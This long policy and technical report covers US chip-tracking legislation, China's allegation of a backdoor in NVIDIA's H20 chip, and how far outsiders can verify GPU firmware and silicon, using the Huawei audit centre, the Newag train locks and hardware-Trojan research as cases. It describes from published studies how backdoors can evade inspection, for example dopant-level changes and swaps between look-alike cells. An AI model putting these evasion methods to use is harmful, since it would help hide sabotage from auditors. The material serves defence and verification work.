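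The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that backs the bill, describes it as forbidding kill switches. But the wording the group quotes is only that it "may not be construed as requiring" one. As with Huizenga's June 2026 amendment, a chipmaker could still add a kill switch voluntarily, and another law could require it.

The committee approved the bill on 26 March 2026, a week after prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting NVIDIA processors to Chinese buyers. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reported a voice vote, while the bill history in *Chip Security Act* (wtfvote.us) lists a recorded vote of 42–0. Either way, there was no sign of organised opposition on the committee.

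By November Congress was considering the Chip Security Act and two other chip bills for its annual defence bill, the National Defense Authorization Act, which it has passed every year for more than half a century. On 3 December Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach three chip-export bills to the defence bill. His was the last approval needed, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). The Chip Security Act is probably one of the three, but as of 4 December congressional leaders had not released the text.

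### What NVIDIA is said to have told a congressman

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group that includes NVIDIA, called the act's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

Representative Bill Foster, however, told MIT Technology Review in an interview published on 12 November 2026 that NVIDIA's representatives had privately answered his technical questions about such safeguards with "yeah, of course we can do this". He said the company never put anything in writing. Foster, a cosponsor of the act, is a former particle physicist who has designed chips. NVIDIA did not respond to the magazine's requests for comment, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nvidia Chip Tracking* (2026).

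This is one politician's memory of unrecorded conversations, but it's plausible, because NVIDIA had by then been demonstrating location software for about a year. The claim is also weaker than it sounds, since the act can be satisfied in several ways, some of which need no new technology. "We can do this" could mean that NVIDIA can identify a chip's country by timing replies. The claim doesn't establish how well that method would work against a smuggler trying to defeat it.

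Foster wants to go further than the act. According to Newsroom America, he told MIT Technology Review that in the new year he would introduce a bill requiring licences to operate advanced GPUs, which would be verified before a chip could connect. He had raised a similar idea in the spring of 2025, when he told Reuters that he wanted regulators to write rules to keep improperly licensed chips from booting up.

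This would be a much bigger change than location pings. A chip that won't start without a licence has an off-switch, because the issuer can refuse to renew the licence. Foster's plan would also make auditing harder. At present, an auditor would be highly suspicious of firmware that stops a GPU when an outside party withholds permission. Under the plan, every advanced GPU might contain such code, and the auditor would have to show that it responds only to the licence.

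### The H20 accusation

NVIDIA designed the H20, a less powerful chip, for the Chinese market to stay within American export limits. On 31 July 2025, about two weeks after the US government said it would let sales resume, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned NVIDIA to explain alleged backdoor risks in the chip.

In its public notice, the regulator said it was concerned because American lawmakers had called for tracking functions in exported chips and unnamed American AI experts had supposedly revealed that NVIDIA's tracking and remote shutdown technology was already mature. It asked for an explanation and supporting documents, but published no analysis of the firmware, no recording of suspicious network traffic and no test in which a chip stopped on command.

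The second ground may come from a misunderstanding of what Americans were saying. When Foster described his plans to Reuters that spring, he said much of the technology for tracking chips was already built into NVIDIA's products, and independent experts agreed. In context, this most likely meant that the chips had the necessary parts, such as keys for signing messages, not that they were reporting their location. But a buyer who reads the statement can't tell whether anyone is using the technology.

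NVIDIA denied the allegation at once, and on 5 August it published the blog post titled *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. The post was aimed at Washington at least as much as Beijing. In it, NVIDIA argued that kill switches would help hackers and hostile states, and compared them to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake. NVIDIA offered no new evidence about the H20, and it's hard to see what a blog post could have offered, since a buyer would hear a denial from the maker whether or not the chip had a backdoor.

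In August the Chinese government urged companies to avoid the H20, especially for government work, and NVIDIA told some of its suppliers to stop work on the chip. The security allegation was one possible reason, but China also wanted its companies to buy domestic chips, and officials resented American remarks that the H20 was a deliberately inferior product.

Later events suggest that Beijing had not found a backdoor. In December 2025 President Trump said he would allow exports of the H200, a much more powerful chip of the same generation. A month later China let three of its largest technology companies buy it, according to a Reuters report cited by the Washington Examiner. If the regulator had discovered a hidden off-switch in the H20, it would have had good reason to expect one in the H200 too. China may have known of a risk and decided that it needed the chips anyway, but the simpler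 explanation is that the summons was a response to American legislation and a way to pressure NVIDIA.

Nobody appears to have publicly demonstrated an undeclared reporting or control function in an AI accelerator. This is some evidence that none exists, because Chinese laboratories have had both the chips and a strong motive to look. The evidence is weak, though, because outsiders took more than three years to notice Juniper's altered Q in firmware that anyone with access could download, and an intelligence service that found a backdoor in an H20 might keep it secret.

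### Is a disclosed mechanism a weakness in itself?

Chipmakers and the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, an American policy organisation, argue that any built-in mechanism adds to a chip's attack surface, the places where an intruder can try to get in. Even if the government and the maker act in good faith, a function that answers messages from outside may contain a programming error, and someone may steal the keys that protect it. Critics often point to the Clipper chip.

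Supporters reply that pinging a chip is neither a backdoor nor a kill switch. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund notes that Clipper was a classified programme with secret algorithms. Under the Chip Security Act, by contrast, companies would run the checks themselves and notify the government only after confirming a diversion. The Fund also argues that location checks would add little risk, because modern GPUs can already prove their identity and configuration to a remote party, a feature cloud companies rely on. According to The Standard, software experts have also said that NVIDIA could build location verification without making its products less secure.

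Separating reporting from control resolves much of the disagreement. The chipmakers' objection is very strong for licensing systems, because an intruder who took one over could stop every chip that depends on it, possibly in many countries at once. Good engineering can reduce that danger but not remove it. An intruder who took over a ping service would learn where chips are and could perhaps make false reports about them, which could be serious for a military data centre but wouldn't stop any work. The supporters are right that a ping in software is a modest addition to a chip that can already sign messages.

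Their argument is weaker when they treat company control as a safeguard. It protects customers from direct access by the American government, but a Chinese buyer worries about what that government could order NVIDIA to do, so a process run entirely by NVIDIA is hardly more reassuring than one run by the Commerce Department.

In August 2025 NVIDIA distinguished backdoors from optional software that the user controls, but that position has also become harder to maintain. Fleet Intelligence was optional and user-controlled when NVIDIA announced it, and still is for most customers, but NVIDIA will require it as a condition of doing business with neoclouds outside the United States. That doesn't make it a backdoor, since every customer knows about it and can read the agent's code. But consent now depends partly on whether a customer is able to refuse, and a company that buys nearly all its chips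 from NVIDIA probably isn't.

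## Can an outsider verify accelerator firmware?

The public source code of NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence agent doesn't cover the GPU's firmware, which NVIDIA ships as signed binaries. An outsider can study the binaries or get a signed report from the chip of what it has loaded, but neither is enough to rule out a backdoor.

### What runs inside a GPU

A recent NVIDIA data-centre GPU first runs its boot ROM, which is part of the silicon and can't be altered after manufacture. The boot ROM starts a small processor called the Foundation Security Processor (FSP). The Linux kernel document *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot* describes the next steps on Hopper and Blackwell GPUs. The FSP finishes its own secure start-up before the host's driver loads. The driver then sends the FSP the location of another firmware image, along with a hash, a public key and a signature. If the signature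 is valid, the FSP starts that image, which then checks and starts a much larger program on the GPU System Processor (GSP).

The GSP sets up the chip and manages its resources. According to NVIDIA's *Chapter 27. GSP Firmware*, it can also take over work that the driver used to do on the server's processor, which can improve performance. Outsiders can't easily read the code that does this work on the GSP, because NVIDIA publishes the source code for its kernel driver (the part of the driver that runs inside the operating system) but not for the GSP firmware.

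| Component | What it does | What an outsider can get |
|---|---|---|
| Boot ROM | Starts the security processor | Nothing published; the code is inside the chip |
| FSP firmware | Checks the next firmware before it runs | No source code |
| GSP firmware | Sets up and manages the GPU | Signed binary files that come with the driver |
| Kernel driver | Connects the operating system to the GPU | Source code |
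| CUDA libraries | Let programs run calculations on the GPU | Binaries |
| nvTrust | Requests and checks attestation reports | Source code |

A signature doesn't hide a file's contents, so an analyst can disassemble signed firmware. Encryption is a bigger obstacle, because a maker can encrypt firmware with a key that only the chip holds, and an analyst can't disassemble it without that key. The driver sends the FSP a hash, key and signature to authenticate the image, not to decrypt it.

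NVIDIA's confidential computing mode, which is meant to keep a customer's data secret from the owner of a rented server, encrypts much of the traffic between the driver and the GPU. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), Gu, Valdez and colleagues from IBM Research and Ohio State University tried to work out how this mode operates on the H100. They added logging to the open driver, swapped in modified libraries to observe the closed software, and compared the results with NVIDIA's patents.

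Even then, Gu and colleagues couldn't establish which processor performs attestation. An NVIDIA talk named the FSP, while the patents name another security processor, SEC2. They argue that this makes no difference to security, since both are inside the trusted part of the chip. That is true for a customer who trusts NVIDIA and worries about the server's owner, but an auditor who suspects NVIDIA needs to know which processor's firmware to inspect.

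The start-up sequence is also uncertain. According to the Linux documentation, SEC2 has no role in it on Hopper or Blackwell, but Gu and colleagues found signs in the driver that SEC2 can start the GSP on Blackwell. Both accounts may be right if Blackwell supports two start-up sequences.

The team also tried to read every address in the 16-megabyte window through which a server can reach the GPU's control registers. In ordinary mode, 7.94% of about 4.2 million reads returned a value. With confidential computing on, 99.78% returned zero and only 1,042 returned a value. NVIDIA hasn't published what most of these registers do, so the team couldn't tell whether the 1,042 were harmless. It also couldn't tell whether a zero meant an unused address or a hidden one. Blocking the registers protects a tenant from the server's owner, but it also hinders an owner looking for a backdoor.

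Gu and colleagues identified six routes by which data moves between the protected parts of the server and the GPU. They found that some routes leaked information outside the encrypted contents, such as the status of commands, and reported this to NVIDIA. They could not assess the route that ordinary CUDA programs use, because its software is closed. They were testing protection against a hostile server owner and weren't looking for functions that NVIDIA might have hidden.

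An auditor would have to examine stored settings as well as code. Software can use the FSP to read and change "knobs" that control features such as error correction and confidential computing, without a firmware update. Some of these values persist when the power is off. Two GPUs with identical firmware can therefore behave differently.

### What attestation proves

As Gu and colleagues reconstructed it for the H100, attestation works like this:

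1. During manufacture, NVIDIA burns a unique secret key into the GPU and issues a certificate for it.
2. When the GPU starts, it computes hashes of its firmware, called measurements. It combines some of these with its secret to produce a second key, the attestation key.
3. The verifier, a program in the customer's virtual machine, collects a chain of five certificates that connects the attestation key to NVIDIA's root certificate. It uses its own copy of the root, in case a compromised driver supplies a false one, and asks an NVIDIA server whether any certificate has been revoked.
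4. The verifier requests a report with 64 measurement records and information identifying the driver and firmware versions. It uses the attestation certificate to check the signature.
5. It downloads NVIDIA's signed list of correct values for those versions and compares them with the report. If any value doesn't match, the GPU fails.

This is good protection against a dealer or data-centre technician who has loaded altered firmware, but it offers none against NVIDIA, which controls the keys, the certificates, the revocation server and the list of correct values. If NVIDIA had put a covert function into a firmware release, the list would contain that release's hashes, and every GPU running the release would pass.

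A sceptical buyer can still use the report. If independent analysts have examined a firmware file, the buyer can compare the GPU's measurements with values computed from that file rather than with NVIDIA's list. This would require NVIDIA to document exactly what each record measures. It would also depend on the GPU measuring itself accurately, and outsiders can't read the code that does the measuring.

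Researchers with physical access to servers have extracted attestation keys from confidential-computing hardware, so a valid signature is weaker evidence when the party holding the machine has a reason to cheat. Attestation also provides little evidence about whether a machine can be shut down remotely. NVIDIA's confidential computing mode protects the secrecy and integrity of data but does not guarantee that the machine will keep running.

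### An open root of trust and paid reviews

Caliptra is an attempt to let outsiders inspect the part of a chip that measures its firmware. AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA announced it in 2022 through the Open Compute Project, an industry group that shares designs for data-centre equipment. It is a block of circuitry that a designer can build into a processor or accelerator, and its circuit design and firmware are both open source. Caliptra holds the chip's identity keys, measures the first firmware the chip loads, and signs the attestation reports.

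On a chip with Caliptra, an auditor could at least check how the measurements are made. But Caliptra covers only a small part of a chip's firmware, and it could sign an accurate measurement of management firmware that contains a backdoor. The auditor would also need some assurance that the manufacturer built the published design without changes, which reading the code cannot provide.

The Open Compute Project's S.A.F.E. programme (Security Appraisal Framework and Enablement), launched in 2023, covers the firmware that Caliptra leaves out. A device maker hires a security company from an approved list and gives it access to the source code. The company then publishes a short signed report that identifies the firmware by its hash and lists any unfixed vulnerabilities. Customers can compare that hash with the one their devices report.

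This spares a maker from showing its source code separately to every large customer, and it is probably the most that many makers would accept. Its main weakness for detecting planted backdoors is that the maker chooses and pays the reviewer. Reviewers also look mostly for vulnerabilities that an outside attacker could exploit. A buyer who suspects the maker of hiding something would want to choose the reviewer and have it look for what the maker may have hidden.

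### From source code to a running chip

A full audit has to connect the code that people read to the code that runs. Reviewers first read the source, but even experienced reviewers can miss a serious fault in a routine they already suspect, as happened with Juniper's firewalls. Someone then has to show that the shipped binary came from that source. A reproducible build should let reviewers check this by compiling the source themselves and comparing the two files, but compilers and build scripts often insert the date, folder names from the programmer's computer, or files in whatever order the disk returns them. Any of these makes the binaries differ, and each difference needs an explanation.

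Even identical binaries can contain a backdoor, because the compiler itself could be rigged. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, described such a compiler in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. When it recognises the login program, it adds a secret password. When it recognises a new version of the compiler, it adds the code for both tricks. Whoever rigged the compiler can then remove that code from its source, and each compiled version will still pass the tricks on to the next. Two auditors who both use the rigged compiler will get identical binaries with the same backdoor.

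David A. Wheeler developed a reply that he called diverse double-compiling. Let A be the suspect compiler and T an unrelated one that can compile A's source code. The auditor does this in two steps:

- T compiles A's source code and produces a new compiler, X. X's machine code differs from A's because T generates code in its own way, but if A is honest, the two should behave identically.
- X compiles A's source code again. If A is honest, the result should be identical to A, byte for byte.

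If A contains Thompson's tricks, the result won't match, because the tricks are in A's binary but not in its source. The method requires A to produce the same output every time, and it would miss the tricks if T contained them too. As with mixing random numbers, the auditor only has to show that the same person is unlikely to have rigged both compilers, not that T is perfect. Wheeler showed that the method works on real compilers, including the widely used GCC.

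None of this would stop a maker from giving honest firmware to the auditors and a special build to one customer. A public log of released binaries makes that much riskier, as long as somebody reads it. People who kept earlier copies of the log will notice if an entry is removed or changed. If customers refuse any firmware whose hash is missing from the log, the maker has to list the special build publicly.

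Attestation completes the chain by showing that a particular chip has loaded a binary from the log. Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which handles AI requests from iPhones on Apple's own servers, combines several of these steps. In 2024 Apple began recording the software for its production servers in a public log and promised to publish the binaries within 90 days. A phone sends requests only to servers whose signed measurements match an entry in the log. Apple also lets researchers run the server software in a virtual machine and has published source code for some security-critical parts.

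Most of the source code remains private, so researchers have to study binaries for much of the system. Apple also makes the chips that produce the measurements. Even so, Apple has shown that a company can publish its server software and enforce a log at scale without releasing its source code, and nothing about GPU firmware obviously prevents NVIDIA from doing the same.

### Matching source to binary at the Huawei centre

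Britain has tried the first half of this chain on a large supplier. The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) opened in Banbury, Oxfordshire, in November 2010 to examine the company's equipment for British telephone networks. Huawei owned the centre, but its staff needed the same security clearance as members of the intelligence services, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) oversaw the technical work.

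According to the HCSEC Oversight Board (2020), the centre's staff first tried to match Huawei's source code to its products in 2011. They couldn't, because a team at Huawei's headquarters had been sending them only the code for features that British operators had bought. In December 2016 Huawei promised the full code and the software needed to build it. The full code seems to have started arriving in 2017. The centre had matched one product by the 2018 review and eight builds by the end of 2019.

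Much of the delay seems to have come from untidy engineering. In its 2019 report, quoted by Converge Digest, the Board complained of outdated build tools, "some of which are non-deterministic", meaning they can turn the same source into different binaries. Huawei also maintained many versions of the same product. In 2019 four British operators were using five versions of its 5G base station, and the centre had to analyse each separately. The Board noted that matching was still a special project for Britain and not a routine result of how Huawei built its software, so the NCSC had no confidence that it would last.

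Huawei made some progress the next year. The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021* records that Huawei met the matching requirement for eight builds during 2020 and had committed to doing so for all the network products it sold in Britain from that December. But the Board found no overall improvement in the quality of Huawei's software. The centre had 39 staff at the time.

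In 2019 the HCSEC Oversight Board said it could give only limited assurance about the long-term risks of Huawei's equipment, and in 2020 the NCSC again advised that only limited assurance was appropriate. Assurance was limited because the code had so many basic defects that an attacker wouldn't have needed a backdoor, not because anyone had found one. The NCSC didn't believe the defects came from interference by the Chinese state.

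That judgement can be hard. In 2019 the centre found critical vulnerabilities in equipment that connects homes to the network. Huawei fixed them, but the fix added a command that switched off a whole layer of protective checks. The HCSEC Oversight Board attributed this to "a complete lack of security awareness", though a more suspicious reader could have called it a deniable backdoor.

American sanctions then forced Huawei to replace components in its products. In July 2020 the NCSC advised operators to stop buying some of these products, because it feared it could no longer provide enough assurance. An audit applies to a particular design, so a major change of parts means redoing much of it. Anyone auditing AI chips would face the same problem with each new generation and every firmware update.

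The Huawei centre proved that outsiders can match a supplier's source code to its binaries. But doing so for eight builds took about eight years, dozens of cleared specialists and a cooperative supplier. A Chinese buyer of NVIDIA chips would start without the source code.

### The Polish trains

The best evidence that outsiders can find a hidden control function without source code comes from Polish railways. Newag makes the Impuls, a passenger train that several Polish companies operate. Some of these trains stopped working after maintenance at independent workshops. One workshop, SPS Mieczkowski, could find no error, and the operator that had hired it charged it penalties that eventually reached 2 million zloty (€462,000), according to Notes from Poland's *Polish manufacturer accused of programming failures into its trains* (2023). The operator then sent the trains back to Newag, which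 charged an additional fee and found that they worked.

SPS hired members of Dragon Sector, a Polish group of security researchers, who copied the software from the trains' controllers and decompiled it. Woźniak recounts in *Newag admits* that they found code that disabled a train under certain conditions, such as when its GPS position was inside areas that covered independent workshops or when it had stood still for more than 21 days.

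One train locked itself every year from 21 November to 1 December and again from 21 December to 1 January. An independent workshop had been due to service it in November 2021. A program that checked separately for "month 11 or later" and "day 21 or later" would leave the same gap in December, so this may have been a lock with a bug. Poland's computer emergency response team considered the researchers' conclusions trustworthy.

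Newag denies building any locks. Its spokesperson told Woźniak that the source code contained no such function, and the company has suggested that competitors or the researchers tampered with the software. In its chronology, Newag (2025) wrote that it couldn't be held responsible for faults caused by unauthorised interference. Yet in its lawsuit against SPS and the researchers, Newag says the researchers installed no modified software. Woźniak, who plainly sides with the researchers, treats this as a reversal. The statement undermines the suggestion that the researchers created the locks, but it doesn't rule out that somebody else did.

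A reproducible build could largely resolve this. If an independent expert compiled Newag's source code and got the same binary the researchers copied from a train, the locks would have to come from Newag's source or its build tools. If the binaries differed, investigators could examine the differences.

The lawsuit began in Warsaw in August 2024. Newag is seeking about €1.4 million for alleged copyright infringement and, according to *Litigation over IT scandal involving Newag trains begins* (Krechetov and Savenkova), defamation. SPS was preparing a counterclaim. The national prosecutor told parliament that prosecutors in Kraków are separately investigating whether someone misled the trains' users and caused them financial loss (Prokurator Krajowy 2024). According to a later answer published by the Sejm, the lower house, the prosecutors planned to consult a scientific institution about how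 the trains were built and when their software was installed.

The copyright claim matters to anyone who wants to audit firmware. The EU's Court of Justice has ruled that a lawful buyer may decompile a program without the maker's permission to correct errors. Newag argues that the ruling doesn't apply because the researchers unlocked the trains by changing stored values and never corrected the software. A buyer who decompiled the firmware of a working GPU might find it even harder to claim to be fixing an error.

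Dragon Sector also had an easier task than a GPU auditor would. The trains had stopped, so the researchers knew there was something to find, and they could copy the software from the controllers. If a covert function in a GPU had never been used, no fault would point to it, and part of the firmware is in a ROM that an analyst can't simply copy. But the Newag case does show that people outside the manufacturer can find such code. It also shows that a manufacturer can deny a finding for years even when the analysts describe precisely how the function works.

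### What automation could change

Much of the cost of these audits is skilled labour, which AI is making cheaper. In the 2025 final of the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by the American defence research agency DARPA, automated systems found 54 vulnerabilities that the organisers had planted in open-source software, at an average cost of about $152 per task. They also found 18 that were already in the software. AI models have improved a great deal since then.

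The contestants had source code and were looking for programming errors. Firmware binaries are harder to read because compiling removes the programmers' comments and most of the names, and a covert function may contain no errors. AI can still help with the slow work of figuring out what thousands of unnamed routines do. For example, a buyer could use it to compare every GSP update with the previous version and work out what each change is for. The same check might have flagged Juniper's new constant in 2012.

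Cheaper analysis doesn't help with code that the analyst can't obtain, and a search that finds nothing doesn't prove that there is no backdoor. Formal verification can prove mathematically that a program meets a specification for every possible input, but the proof covers only the properties specified. NVIDIA already writes some of its security firmware in SPARK, a programming language designed for this. Proving that a program never writes outside its allotted memory would rule out one of the best ways to hide a deniable backdoor, because a planted memory error would make the proof fail. A deliberate routine that reports the chip's location could still pass, since it might make no memory errors.

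To exclude that routine, the specification would have to list everything the firmware may send and every command it may carry out, and the proof would have to cover the binary as well as the source. Researchers have done something close to this for seL4, a small operating-system kernel. The original proof covered fewer than 10,000 lines of code, and the project took about 20 person-years. Later work extended the proof to the compiled binary, so users don't have to trust the compiler. GPU firmware is far larger. AI could write much of the proof, but the verifiers would normally need NVIDIA's source code. The buyer would also have to decide which reporting and control functions the specification should allow.

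## Can the silicon itself be inspected?

Even a complete proof about a GPU's firmware would assume that the circuits running it work as designed. A hardware Trojan could let through a command that the firmware is supposed to refuse, or make the chip's secret keys predictable, and reading the code would not reveal it. It could also falsify the measurements that attestation relies on. Unlike a firmware backdoor, a hardware Trojan stays for the life of the chip, because no update can remove it.

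An inspector can take a chip apart and photograph its circuits. How much the photographs reveal depends on what the inspector can compare them with.

### Factory changes and designed-in functions

Most companies that design chips don't make them. They send a layout file, which gives the shape and position of every transistor and wire, to a factory called a foundry. NVIDIA, for example, mainly uses TSMC in Taiwan. Someone who intercepts the file, or a single employee at the foundry, could add or replace circuits before production. An inspector who has the original layout can look for such changes by comparing it with the finished chip.

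This comparison can't find a function that was in the layout from the start. If NVIDIA's own engineers had designed a hidden off-switch, the foundry would print it and the chip would match its layout. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues, 2026) explicitly assumes that the finished design is free of backdoors, so it doesn't cover those introduced by disloyal employees at the design company, rigged design software or malicious circuit blocks bought from other firms.

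The comparison is therefore useful to NVIDIA if it worries about TSMC, or to a government that trusts the designer but not the factory. It is of little use to a Chinese buyer who distrusts NVIDIA and doesn't have the layout. Such a buyer could compare chips with one another, but this would only reveal a change present in some of them and not others.

To find a function designed into a chip, an inspector has to work out what the circuits do. This means recovering a netlist, a list of all the logic gates and the connections between them, from thousands of images, and then interpreting it. Researchers call a raw netlist a "sea of gates", according to *SoK* (Karadağ, Klix and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 187 papers on reverse engineering hardware. The netlist has no names or comments, much like a firmware binary, and it also contains errors from damaged samples and misread images. Karadağ,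 Klix and colleagues expect that people will always have to correct some of these errors by hand.

Inspection would be far easier if the maker disclosed the design's source code. Reviewers could read the code for hidden functions, and inspectors could then use images of the chip to check that the foundry had built that design and added nothing. Caliptra's published circuit design lets reviewers do the first step for one small block of a chip. No comparable source code is public for the rest of an NVIDIA GPU.

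### A weakened generator that passed its tests

A chip can differ from its design even if every wire is in the right place. Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues demonstrated this in *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans* (2013), using a design derived from the random number generator behind the RDRAND instruction in Intel's Ivy Bridge processors. They changed only the impurities that give transistors their electrical properties, not the wiring or the transistors' visible shapes, so ordinary optical inspection would not have shown the difference.

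The altered generator's output depended on as few as 32 unpredictable bits. That leaves about 4.3 billion possibilities, which a computer can search quickly, so keys made from the output would not be secure. The output still passed NIST's statistical tests, which can't detect this kind of rigging. The generator also passed its built-in self-test, which for security reasons is the only functional test the design allows. Becker and colleagues concluded that self-tests are good at finding manufacturing defects but not Trojans.

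Their second example changed only how much power part of an encryption circuit used. Every calculation still came out right, but someone who measured the power could recover the secret key.

Both examples were laboratory exercises. The team knew of no hardware Trojan that anyone had found in a real product, and thought that an attacker's main difficulty would be learning enough about the design and its tests. This is somewhat reassuring for a designer worried about a foundry, but not for a buyer worried about the designer, because the designer already knows the design and its tests.

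A year later, *Reversing Stealthy Dopant-Level Circuits* (Sugawara, Suzuki and colleagues, 2014) showed that such changes are visible in a scanning electron microscope, which forms an image by sweeping a beam of electrons across a surface and can resolve much finer detail than an optical microscope. The test chip used the same kind of change for a legitimate purpose, to hide its design from competitors. Its altered parts were hard to tell apart under an optical microscope, but they differed in brightness under the electron microscope.

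To see these differences, inspectors have to photograph an extra layer of the chip at up to four times the usual magnification, which takes up to 16 times as many images. Sugawara and colleagues estimated that one encryption circuit of about 15,000 gates would take 77 images at the lower magnification, so it could take more than 1,200 at the higher one. Their chip also used the older 180-nanometre process, which dates from about 1999. Dorschel and colleagues expect that capturing such images at an even quality across a whole chip would be expensive and difficult.

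The result was encouraging for people looking for Trojans but worrying for companies protecting trade secrets. Even a chipmaker with no backdoor to hide makes its circuits harder to audit when it disguises them to stop competitors from copying them.

### Forty changes in four chips

The best public test of how well inspectors can find factory changes is *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, a 2023 study by Puschner, Moos and colleagues in Bochum, Germany. They compared four real chips with layout files that Thorben Moos had secretly altered. Moos had designed the chips during his doctorate, so the team had both the chips and the files. According to Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips*, nobody could alter the finished chips, so Moos changed the layouts instead. This produces the same kind of mismatch as a change at the factory.

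He made ten changes per chip by adding or replacing standard cells, the small ready-made circuits that designers combine to build logic. His colleagues didn't know what he had changed or where. They milled and etched away the silicon from the back of each chip until they reached the lowest layer of circuits, took several thousand electron-microscope images, and used software to check each cell against the layout.

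| Chip generation | Cells | Area imaged | Changes found | False alarms | Imaging | Analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 2.09 mm² | 10 of 10 | 136 | 34 hours | 2 hours |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 1.85 mm² | 10 of 10 | 6 | 23 hours | 3 hours |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 1.05 mm² | 10 of 10 | 15 | 53 hours | 5 hours |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 0.96 mm² | 7 of 10 | 360 | 36 hours | 4 hours |

The team found 37 of the 40 changes, although Moos had altered only about one cell in 85,000. The 517 false alarms are few enough for people to check by eye. Dust and debris caused 161 of them, and on the 28 nm chip a single hair could hide a whole row of cells. A clean room and a microscope built for imaging chips would probably have helped.

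All three misses were replaced cells on the 28 nm chip. The team published its images, and Dorschel and colleagues later used a better method to find all 40 of Moos's changes in the same images. They also got fewer false alarms on three of the four chips.

But Moos had placed his changes at random, which a careful attacker wouldn't do. Dorschel and colleagues found that some cells with different functions look the same in these images. The 28 nm chip's cell library had five such pairs, the 90 nm and 40 nm libraries had one each, and the 65 nm library had none. If someone at the factory swapped one member of a pair for the other, the chip would probably pass the comparison. Sharper images of the same type might not help, because the researchers had already averaged many examples of each cell to remove noise. A different imaging method might help, and so might electrical tests, which they didn't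 try.

Avoiding look-alike cells is the remedy with the least overhead, as it would barely increase a chip's area or reduce its speed. Designers can also arrange a layout to leave less room for additions. *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs* describes a contest on layouts for a 7 nm process, in which four teams totaling 23 designers tried to do this while three specialists attacked their work. Even the best layouts had some weaknesses that the attackers could exploit.

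### From 28 nanometres to an AI accelerator

The 28 nm generation dates from about 2010. The largest chip in the Bochum test had about 15 million transistors, assuming ten per cell. NVIDIA's H100 has 80 billion, more than 5,000 times as many. According to EPFL's *X-ray world record*, advanced chips hold more than 100 million transistors per square millimetre. At that density, the H100's transistors would take up about 800 mm².

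The Bochum team needed 36 hours to image just under 1 mm² of the 28 nm chip. At that speed, one microscope would take about 3.4 years to cover 800 mm². The H100 would take longer because it belongs to a 4 nm generation, whose smaller features need finer images, and halving the width of a pixel quadruples the number of pixels. (Generation names no longer match any measurement on the chip, but the features do keep shrinking.)

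A determined state could finish the 3.4 years of imaging in under two weeks by cutting a chip into pieces and dividing them among 100 microscopes. The bigger problem is that almost nobody has publicly shown how to reverse engineer modern chips. Leaving aside very old chips, Karadağ and colleagues found 40 reverse-engineering papers that gave the chip's generation. Most covered 180 nm to 28 nm. Only four dealt with the type of transistor introduced around 2012, at 22 nm, and none with the type that replaced it in the most advanced chips around 2022. The researchers conclude that nobody can properly verify chips from current generations.

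Saarinen, a cryptographer at Tampere University in Finland, is even more pessimistic. In *Chip related security and availability* (2025), Saarinen puts the state of the art in chip inspection at 40 nm "with luck" and calls it nearly impossible to find a planted backdoor in a modern chip.

Both assessments cover only open research. The equipment costs millions of dollars, and the people who use it are mostly in national security and supply-chain work and have little reason to publish. An intelligence service may well be able to do much more than the papers suggest, but an ordinary buyer can't rely on that.

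Most of an accelerator consists of arithmetic units and memory, repeated many times. An inspector could save a lot of work by photographing in fine detail only the small processors that start and manage the chip, and simply checking that the repeated parts match. At the Bochum team's speed, photographing a few square millimetres would take days rather than years. But the inspector would need a map of the chip to find these processors, and a Trojan could be somewhere else.

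### X-rays and infrared

Electron microscopy of this kind destroys the chip, so an inspected chip can never be used in a server. Other methods leave the chip usable, at least in principle, but they are either much coarser or limited to tiny areas.

*The Naked Chip* (Levi and Aeppli, 2022) describes a way to image a chip's wiring with X-rays from a synchrotron, a building-sized machine that accelerates electrons to produce an extremely bright beam. Levi and Aeppli tilt the chip, rotate it in the beam and record how the wiring scatters the X-rays. Software then reconstructs the wiring in three dimensions. In an early test, they put a small flaw in the design file for one layer, and the mismatch with the real chip was obvious. The Bochum team later did the same on a larger scale.

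| Method | Finest detail | What it covered | State of the chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrared camera | 1.1 to 1.9 micrometres per pixel | Whole chips | Still mounted in a product |
| Commercial X-ray tools | 300 nm to 1 micrometre | Varies | Intact |
| Synchrotron, wide scan | 500 nm | A square 0.3 mm across, in 30 hours | Intact |
| NIST laboratory X-ray tool | 75 to 80 nm | About 1,200 cubic micrometres, in 10 hours | Thinned |
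| Synchrotron, close scan | 19 nm | An area 0.04 mm across, in 60 hours | Intact |
| Synchrotron record | 4 nm | A tiny sample, in 40 hours | Cut up |

Imaging 800 mm² at the speed of the 19 nm scan would take more than 3,000 years. Levi and Aeppli expect brighter sources and better optics to supply up to 10,000 times as many X-rays one day. If the speed rose in proportion, the scan would take about four months.

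Part of that improvement has arrived. Physics Today's *Imaging advance enables 3D maps of the smallest microchips* (2024) reported that researchers at the Paul Scherrer Institute in Switzerland had reached 4 nm resolution by taking many short exposures and correcting for a wobble in the beam. An upgrade to their synchrotron could in theory cut the 40 hours to one. The sample came from a commercial 7 nm chip, so X-rays can now resolve the features of a fairly advanced processor. In USC Viterbi's *Researchers demonstrate 3D x-ray imaging of integrated circuits* (2024), Levi said that, with a few upgrades, there was no real barrier to offering even finer imaging of chips as a service.

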